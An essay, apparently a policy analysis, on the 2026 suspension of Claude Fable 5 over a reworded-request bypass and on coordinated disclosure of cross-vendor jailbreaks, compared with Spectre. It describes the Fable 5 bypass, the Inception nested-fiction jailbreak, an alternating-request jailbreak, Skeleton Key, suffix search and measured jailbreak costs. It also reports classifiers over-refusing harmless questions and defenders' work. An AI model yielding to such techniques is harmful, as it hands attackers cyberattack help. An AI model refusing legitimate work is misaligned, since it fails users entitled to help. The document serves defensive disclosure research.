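In June 2026 a dispute over one bypass took a commercial model off the market for nearly three weeks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's version of events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 had safeguards that made a public release acceptable.

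Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, soon got past some of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials that the researchers had used a series of prompts to get information useful for cyberattacks. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

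Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, says that officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. They feared that people could bypass the model's safeguards in ways that threatened national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that officials had misunderstood a narrow problem. The two sides disagree about what the government asked for. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote afterwards that the administration had told Amodei to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat.

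At 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government has said little publicly about its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order gave no details of the security concern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access* reports that White House officials were already worried about the underlying model's capacity for potent cyberattacks. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used the same method, though Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* notes that the evidence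 was unclear. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion. CyberScoop reports that Senator Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given what he called the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

### Ordinary repair work or a bypass?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, read the research report because Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her Luta Security post, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes the experiment. The researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned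 its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris doesn't regard this as a bypass, because defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day. She argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at this work. Anthropic's account differs slightly, saying that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both could be describing the same kind of script, because a test usually has to trigger the original flaw to show that a repair works, and code that triggers a flaw is also the beginning of an exploit.

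Anthropic said the method had exposed nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, during a dispute about its product. Moussouris's reading of the report supports Anthropic's description of the behaviour, but she doesn't say she repeated the comparison with other models.

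The government's worry also had some basis. Fable 5 had refused a task in one wording and done much of it in another. Because the researchers used known and planted flaws, their experiment couldn't show whether the same approach would uncover serious unknown ones. Anthropic says it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. An official who had to decide within a day might reasonably have wanted someone other than the vendor to check.

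### What the repair did

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

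Anthropic also says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say how many more. Moussouris had predicted the increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defenders now get a weaker model for ordinary work and that most of them will never qualify for Mythos 5.

The 99 percent figure doesn't refute her claim that the behaviour can't meaningfully be fixed. She had said that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence, and Anthropic says this one did, without saying by how much. According to a list Anthropic published later, its classifiers are meant to block the automatic generation of exploits but not the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities, which it counts as benign. A request to repair a program and test the result can involve both, so a classifier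 that stops the reported technique will probably stop some honest repairs as well.

Some of these refusals come from the margin that Anthropic deliberately leaves around harmful requests, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judges the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the company has since narrowed the margin for biology, so that the classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests. A vendor can therefore become safer against jailbreaks without any technical progress by refusing more, so a claim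 that a jailbreak has been fixed means little unless the vendor also reports how refusals changed.

### What to ask of a fix

Someone who thinks of a jailbreak as a bug will expect a patch by a certain date, and a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. The demand Sacks describes, to fix the problem or remove the model, is consistent with this view. It is reasonable for a single technique, and Anthropic more or less met it in under three weeks. But the test covers only the reported technique. If another wording works the next day, the same rule would require removing the model again. Anthropic argues that this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but AISI's finding that every system it tested could be bypassed supports this argument.

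For a class of vulnerability, a vendor would have to state how much risk remains. Sharma and colleagues give a simple illustration, in which making a weapon takes $N$ steps and the attacker needs help with each. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six questions in ten. If an attacker has the same 60 percent chance at every step, and the steps are independent, the chance of detailed help with all of them is

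$$0.6^{N},$$

which for ten steps is about 0.6 percent. The researchers offer this as an illustration and not an estimate. A universal jailbreak would ruin the calculation, because it makes success at one step a strong sign of success at the next. That is why safeguards that still let through occasional answers may be adequate for some dangers, provided that nobody finds a method that works throughout.

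The vendor would also have to say how hard an attack is. A useful statement would give the testers' skill and equipment, what they knew about the safeguards, how long they worked and what they got from the model. The hours alone aren't enough, since the same system can withstand a bounty programme and fail against experts with automated tools. The vendor should also say whether the jailbroken model could still do the forbidden task competently.

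Because some attacks will succeed anyway, monitoring has to be part of the fix. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy harms its relations with them. It has also promised to monitor the channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock. A vendor's response time should depend on how serious the jailbreak is, and Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, to help set it.

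Finally, a fix needs a limit on wrongly refused requests. For the second version of their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues capped refusals of harmless requests at between 0.5 and 5 percent in three sets of test conversations, then chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those caps. However, limiting the average over all users isn't enough. Their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points overall, but the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. If one user in a hundred is a chemist, a filter could refuse a third of the chemists' questions and still add only about a third of a percentage point to the overall refusal rate.

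### Refusals and slowdowns

Engineers first defended against Spectre by stopping speculation at every branch. This was effective, but it nearly tripled the running time of Chrome's JavaScript, which was too much to be practical. The first Constitutional Classifiers had a similar problem, refusing 44 percent of traffic. Engineers then found more practical measures for both. Masking array positions slowed Chrome's JavaScript by about 10 percent, and Anthropic ran its larger classifier only on conversations that the probe had picked out.

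If the estimate of about 1 percent is right, the newer classifiers' computing overhead compares well with that of Spectre's defences. Wrong refusals are a different kind of problem. A program slowed by 10 percent still gives the right answer, and its owner can measure the delay or buy a faster processor, but a person whose question is wrongly blocked may get no answer, and more computing power won't help. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, which is closer to a slowdown because the user still gets a response. However, the older model may fail on a hard programming problem that the newer one would have solved.

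The fixes for Spectre also slow programs according to what the programs do, regardless of their owners' profession. Wrong refusals are most likely to affect people whose legitimate work resembles the harm, such as toxicologists and security engineers. Moussouris complains that this group includes the defenders the safeguards are supposed to help.

### What "inherent" doesn't excuse

When one company's latest model takes five hours to jailbreak and another's takes 30 minutes, the difference can't come from a limitation that all language models share. The company with the weaker safeguards could evidently have done more, so calling jailbreaks "inherent" doesn't excuse a vendor for not working on them.

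Some failures around a model are also ordinary software bugs that don't stem from the nature of language models. During the bounty programme for the prototype classifiers, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had detected the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after it flagged them. An engineer can fix such an error completely and add a test to catch it if it returns. The configuration problem that kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5 was presumably also such a bug.

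The harder cases are weaknesses that looked inherent to a safeguard until someone redesigned it. A classifier that reads only answers can't understand one written in a private code that the question defines. More training couldn't have given it the missing information, but Anthropic could let it read the question too. Redesign may also fix weaknesses that remain today, so "inherent" should mean that nobody has yet repaired the weakness without unacceptable drawbacks, and a vendor that uses the word should be ready to show what it tried.

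Anthropic may well be right that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance, but that didn't affect whether the Amazon researchers had found something dangerous. The comparison with other models was relevant to that question, and an independent body could have repeated it. Regulators could likewise ask a vendor to match the resistance that a competitor has already demonstrated at a similar rate of wrong refusals. That target would rise whenever someone built a better safeguard.

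## How should vendors coordinate over a jailbreak that affects them all?

Researchers reported Spectre and Meltdown in June 2017, and the companies they told kept both flaws secret for about six months while they prepared repairs. Such an embargo is the usual way to handle a flaw that several vendors share, and a jailbreak that works on every vendor's model looks like a case for one. But Spectre's embargo ended early and angered many of the people it left out.

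### Who knew about Spectre

Intel, AMD and Arm needed to know about Spectre first, because they could change the chips or the microcode. Microsoft, Google and Apple then had to adapt their operating systems, and the large cloud companies had to protect customers who shared a machine. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) describes these groups as three tiers of notification. No vendor asked the CERT Coordination Center, where Manion managed vulnerability analysis, to help with Spectre before it became public.

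Intel also told some of its customers, including the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Other vendors and the US Department of Homeland Security were not told. A Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei had also known before the public did. According to MeriTalk, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM reported having contacted the US government in advance.

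Information about the flaws began to appear in public in November 2017. The press reported them in early January, and the companies disclosed them on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned. Intel said the leak had prevented it from telling the US government before the announcement, as it had intended.

Many organisations then had to work out quickly what the flaws were and whether they mattered. Some of the fixes were also faulty. Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable, a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting, and an early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel memory it was supposed to protect. Manion attributes these failures to the technology's complexity and, in some cases, to lack of time.

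### What Congress and the coordinators made of it

Later that January, leaders of the House commerce committee asked seven chief executives to explain why they had needed an "information embargo", as the Benton Institute's *House Commerce Committee Leaders Demand Answers on Spectre and Meltdown Cyber Flaws* (2018) reports. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on 11 July, which Intel declined to attend. Several senators objected to the order in which people had been told. Bill Nelson called it "totally unacceptable" that Intel's Chinese customers knew before the US government, according to Bay News 9 (2018). Maggie Hassan wanted to require suppliers of federal equipment to notify Homeland Security promptly. Thune accepted that involving Huawei had been "perhaps necessary", but thought it raised questions about supply chain security. According to a law firm's summary, Wiley Connect's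 *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*, legislation on disclosure was "far from imminent".

Manion was less critical and called the process "reasonably successful", since competitors had cooperated and large providers had protected many users at once. But he thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and too little about the people who would have to respond. His centre normally tells more organisations and accepts a higher risk of early publication. He also argued that an embargo should be shorter when more parties are involved, and that a case of this size was never likely to stay secret for long.

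FIRST, an international association of security response teams, had published guidelines for such cases in June 2017, before Spectre became public. The revised edition, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), recommends a reasonable embargo unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it. For flaws that affect too many vendors to stay secret, it describes a compromise, which is to publish a limited notice that gives the product, the worst possible outcome and the date when details will follow, but not how the flaw works. OpenSSL's developers did this for their widely used encryption library in 2016 and gave users five days to prepare.

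### Two jailbreaks and seven vendors

The CERT Coordination Center coordinated the jailbreak case that most resembles Spectre. Its note VU#667211, published in April 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' services. David Kuzsmar reported the first, called Inception, which has the model imagine a fictional scenario with a second one inside it where the usual rules don't apply. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which asks the model how it should not answer a question, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary requests.

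The note lists eight services as affected by Inception: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Liddle's jailbreak affected all of them except Meta AI. The CERT Coordination Center judged both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but concluded that the services shared a "systemic weakness" that made abuse more likely. The note gives no success rates or model versions, so nobody can compare its findings with the transfer rates measured in other studies.

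The centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, which it lists as Grok's vendor, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17 days. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is not on the list of vendors.

Of the seven vendors with entries, only DeepSeek has a statement in the note. It is dated 27 March and deals mostly with whether the model had leaked internal information. In the example DeepSeek received, the model appeared to reveal its system prompt and some "internal parameters". DeepSeek said the model had made these up and nothing had leaked. It therefore classed the report as a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

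In context, DeepSeek seems to have been denying a leak rather than explaining why the same words worked on other companies' models, so its reply is weak evidence against a shared cause. But it illustrates how a vendor can accept that a jailbreak works, treat it as routine and see no reason to act with other vendors, which is a problem for any coordinator.

The note is also inconsistent about which vendors were affected and how they responded. Its text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but DeepSeek's status entry is "Not Affected" for the first and "Unknown" for the second. According to the text, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the entries for the other six vendors say that the centre received no statement. The text doesn't name the vendors that made changes or describe what they changed. A business that had built a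 product on one of these models couldn't tell from the note whether the model was now protected.

Congressional leaders raised a similar concern after Spectre. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* describes their letter to the centre about imprecise language that could give companies and users a false sense of security. For jailbreaks, "not affected" is especially imprecise because it could mean that the exact prompt failed, that the vendor has blocked it, or that the vendor doesn't consider a jailbreak a vulnerability.

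### Warnings from the people who publish attacks

Some researchers have warned developers directly. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results on their computed suffixes with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing them in 2023. Anthropic briefed other developers before it published its work on many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. That June, Microsoft announced Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that gets a model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing. It had worked on models from several companies, and Microsoft said it had shared the findings with other providers.

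The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, has helped pass on warnings about jailbreaks. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. Even with an early warning, vendors may not be able to fix the problem quickly. They could block the suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found, but anyone could run the same kind of search again and get new ones.

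In July 2026 a jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak that works on all leading models and to be withholding it for disclosure. This remains only a claim until someone independent confirms it. An embargo makes such claims hard to check because the evidence has to stay secret. A trusted coordinator could help by testing the method and announcing only whether it works and on which models.

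### When an embargo helps

An embargo is useful if the secret is likely to last until a repair is ready. Suppose that $n$ organisations know the secret, that each leaks it at an average rate of $\lambda$ per month, and that outsiders rediscover it at a rate of $\rho$ per month. If these events are independent, the chance that the secret lasts $t$ months is

$$e^{-(n\lambda+\rho)t}.$$

As an invented example, let $\lambda$ be 0.01 and suppose nobody rediscovers the flaw. With ten organisations, a six-month embargo has a 55 percent chance of holding. With 50, the chance falls to 5 percent, and the embargo would have to be cut to about five weeks to restore the 55 percent chance. This is Manion's point about large cases. Rediscovery also makes a long embargo less likely to hold. If only ten organisations know but outsiders find the flaw every two months on average, a six-month embargo has a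 3 percent chance of holding, while a one-month embargo has a 55 percent chance.

SQL injection as a class could never have met these conditions, because every programmer who wrote database queries would have had to be told, and the technique was easy to work out once people knew it existed. But an individual product with the flaw usually has one vendor, who can rewrite the query and ship an update. Manion calls disclosure between one finder and one vendor "largely a solved problem".

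Spectre met the conditions only in part. Few companies designed the chips, but many more had to adapt their software. Vendors could prepare mitigations by an agreed date, but these didn't remove the cause. Rediscovery is harder to assess. Manion notes that researchers had discussed these security issues in 1995, and that more than 20 years passed before anyone acted. But the 2017 reports came from several sources, so by then other people were evidently working on the same idea.

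A flaw can also resurface repeatedly without anyone coordinating a response. FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in how some web servers pass requests to programs. Someone found it in 2001, and others rediscovered it many times without checking which other products it affected. People didn't investigate it widely and assign it 14 CVE numbers until 2016, when an exploit turned up in real use.

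Jailbreaks of hosted models come closest to meeting the first two conditions. A handful of companies run the most capable models, and they can change a model or its classifier without asking customers to install anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it. Such a fix covers only one technique, but an embargo only has to last until that fix is in place.

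Hosted vendors also have less need to fix a jailbreak at the same time. When a software company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and FIRST warns that this may expose other vendors whose products share it. A hosted company can adjust its classifier without publishing anything for attackers to compare, so vendors can block a jailbreak on different days with little risk that the first fix will reveal the method. Only the public description of the method has to wait until every vendor has blocked it or a deadline has passed.

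How fast outsiders rediscover a jailbreak depends heavily on the model. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against each of four models. Its own announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. The search found 448 universal jailbreaks on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding the first one cost roughly $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Random combination alone found 63 on Grok and 18 on Gemini. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,000 of testing.

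Keeping one jailbreak secret for months would do little to protect a model if another can be found for $58. It would do more to protect the two models that withstood the search. Even for those models, months would probably be too long, given that the UK AI Security Institute's experts sometimes needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol.

Embargoes work poorly for open-weight models. Developers can release a more resistant version, but they can't recall the copies people already have, so those copies stay vulnerable after the jailbreak is published. Secrecy also does little to stop people who run the model themselves, since they can remove its refusals directly. An embargo can still help a business that builds a service on an open-weight model, because its customers can only send the model messages. The business could add a filter before publication, but someone would first have to identify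 the business and warn it. The CERT Coordination Center had the same difficulty with its 2020 note.

For a new technique that works on hosted models, vendors should probably aim for an embargo of days or a few weeks. Each vendor should start blocking the technique as soon as it can, and the finder should be free to publish when the embargo ends. An old technique such as role-play is already public, so a new wording of it doesn't qualify for an embargo. Vendors need another way to deal with old techniques and the steady supply of new wordings.

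### Public notices and standing exchanges

A public notice about the class of jailbreak can reach people whom a private warning would miss, including businesses that use open-weight models. It is less useful for one secret technique. FIRST's limited notice leaves out the type of vulnerability, which is fine for most software users because they only need to know which update to expect. But a business that relies on a language model would need to know what sort of input to look for, and if the jailbreak is written in plain language, a clear description of the method may reveal most of the attack.

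Notices work better for weaknesses that are already well known. A warning that nested fictional scenarios bypass many models' safeguards gives attackers little they couldn't find elsewhere, and it reminds businesses to limit what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals.

Vendors can share the details of a jailbreak privately. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities (which include jailbreaks), threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum announced it on 28 March, while the embargo on VU#667211 was still in force. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards,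 designing tests or producing training data to close a known gap.

Such an exchange doesn't need a release date for each jailbreak. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared whole repositories of jailbreaks. A vendor can test each new model against such a repository and look for patterns that a single report wouldn't reveal. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements in its members' safety and security, but it gives no figures, so readers can't tell how many jailbreaks the members shared or how quickly anyone blocked them.

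A shared scale could help members decide which reports need urgent attention. By early November 2026, the Forum had released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework against different jailbreaks and take comments until 21 December.

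The framework resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July. Both rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

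The severity rating a vendor gives a jailbreak can depend on its competitors' models. If a poorly protected model already gives attackers the same help, a jailbreak that extracts it from a better protected model gets a low score. That is a sensible measure of the immediate danger, but if several vendors had the same weakness, each could cite the others as a reason not to hurry a fix.

Anthropic's draft also gives a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Confidentiality therefore lowers the severity rating and may reduce the pressure to fix the jailbreak, even though it could leak the next day. The draft partly corrects for this by letting assessors raise the final rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and a fix is unlikely soon.

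### A government clearing house

Researchers outside the companies can't use a private exchange among members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they have found. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he knows the problem firsthand but also has a stake in it. A government clearing house could give researchers one place to report jailbreaks, check the reports and pass them on to every affected vendor.

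The CERT Coordination Center, which CISA sponsors, did much of this for VU#667211. It notified seven vendors, though over several weeks, and published a statement from one. A clearing house can distribute a report, but it would need either legal powers or a firm publication date to make vendors respond.

Vendors also have reasons to be wary of governments. A government may be both a vendor's customer and its regulator, as Manion told the Senate. After the dispute that took Fable 5 off the market, a company might well hesitate to tell officials about a jailbreak voluntarily. The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports, because companies will share less if each exchange could trigger a legal duty. That is a reasonable concern about early warnings, but it also suits companies that would rather not report.

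Vendors may need to give governments more advance notice than some have offered. Under one programme, Microsoft told qualified governments about vulnerabilities five days before publication. Spectre leaked six days before its planned publication, so that notice would have come a day after the leak.

Manion doubted that one global coordinator could handle every case that involves many vendors. He preferred a more formal network of the national coordinators that already worked together, including those of Japan, Finland and the Netherlands. For jailbreaks, each coordinator could deal with the developers in its own country and share reports with the others. He also suggested a charity or company independent of any one government, which might suit vendors who distrust officials.

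### Competition law, secrecy and outsiders

Rivals who meet to discuss their products risk breaking competition law. Passing on a jailbreak so that each company can block it is fairly easy to defend, because customers benefit and the companies learn little about each other's plans. Agreeing to refuse the same kinds of request, or to delay new models until everyone is ready, would be riskier because it limits what customers can buy. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but this is its own assessment. Vendors can reduce the risk further by communicating through a coordinator, which sends each vendor the same report and collects their answers separately.

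Secrecy is harder to defend because an embargo can protect a vendor's reputation as well as its users, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the text of the Forum's agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know how, or whether, it is enforced. The commenter still sees an advantage in private channels, because companies may agree to share research with each other that they would never publish.

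A publication deadline answers part of this objection. The CERT Coordination Center published VU#667211 even though most of the vendors had not sent a statement. The Forum could also publish how many jailbreaks its members exchange and how long they typically take to block one, since neither figure would help an attacker.

The clearest weakness of the Forum's exchange is that it leaves out some affected vendors. DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI are not members, although models from all three appear in VU#667211. An attacker whom one company refuses can go to another, and in FAR.AI's tests xAI's model was the cheapest of the four to jailbreak. The Forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. But membership alone isn't enough, since Google is a member and its Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against techniques that were already public.

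Including foreign developers raises the senators' complaint about Huawei again, because a company in China could learn how to extract hacking help from an American model before the model's vendor had blocked the method. Vendors of hosted models can block a method at different times, so a coordinator could first tell the companies whose models would do the most harm if jailbroken, then tell everyone else once those companies had blocked it. By then the report would be of little use against those companies' models. Companies told later would have less time before publication, as X did in 2025, so the coordinator would have to allow for them when setting the deadline.

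A small developer may also be unable to build a classifier in a week, even if it hears about the jailbreak early. It would benefit more from a report that included test prompts or a ready-made filter. The Forum says it intends to share safety tools with non-members, including some that are too sensitive to publish.
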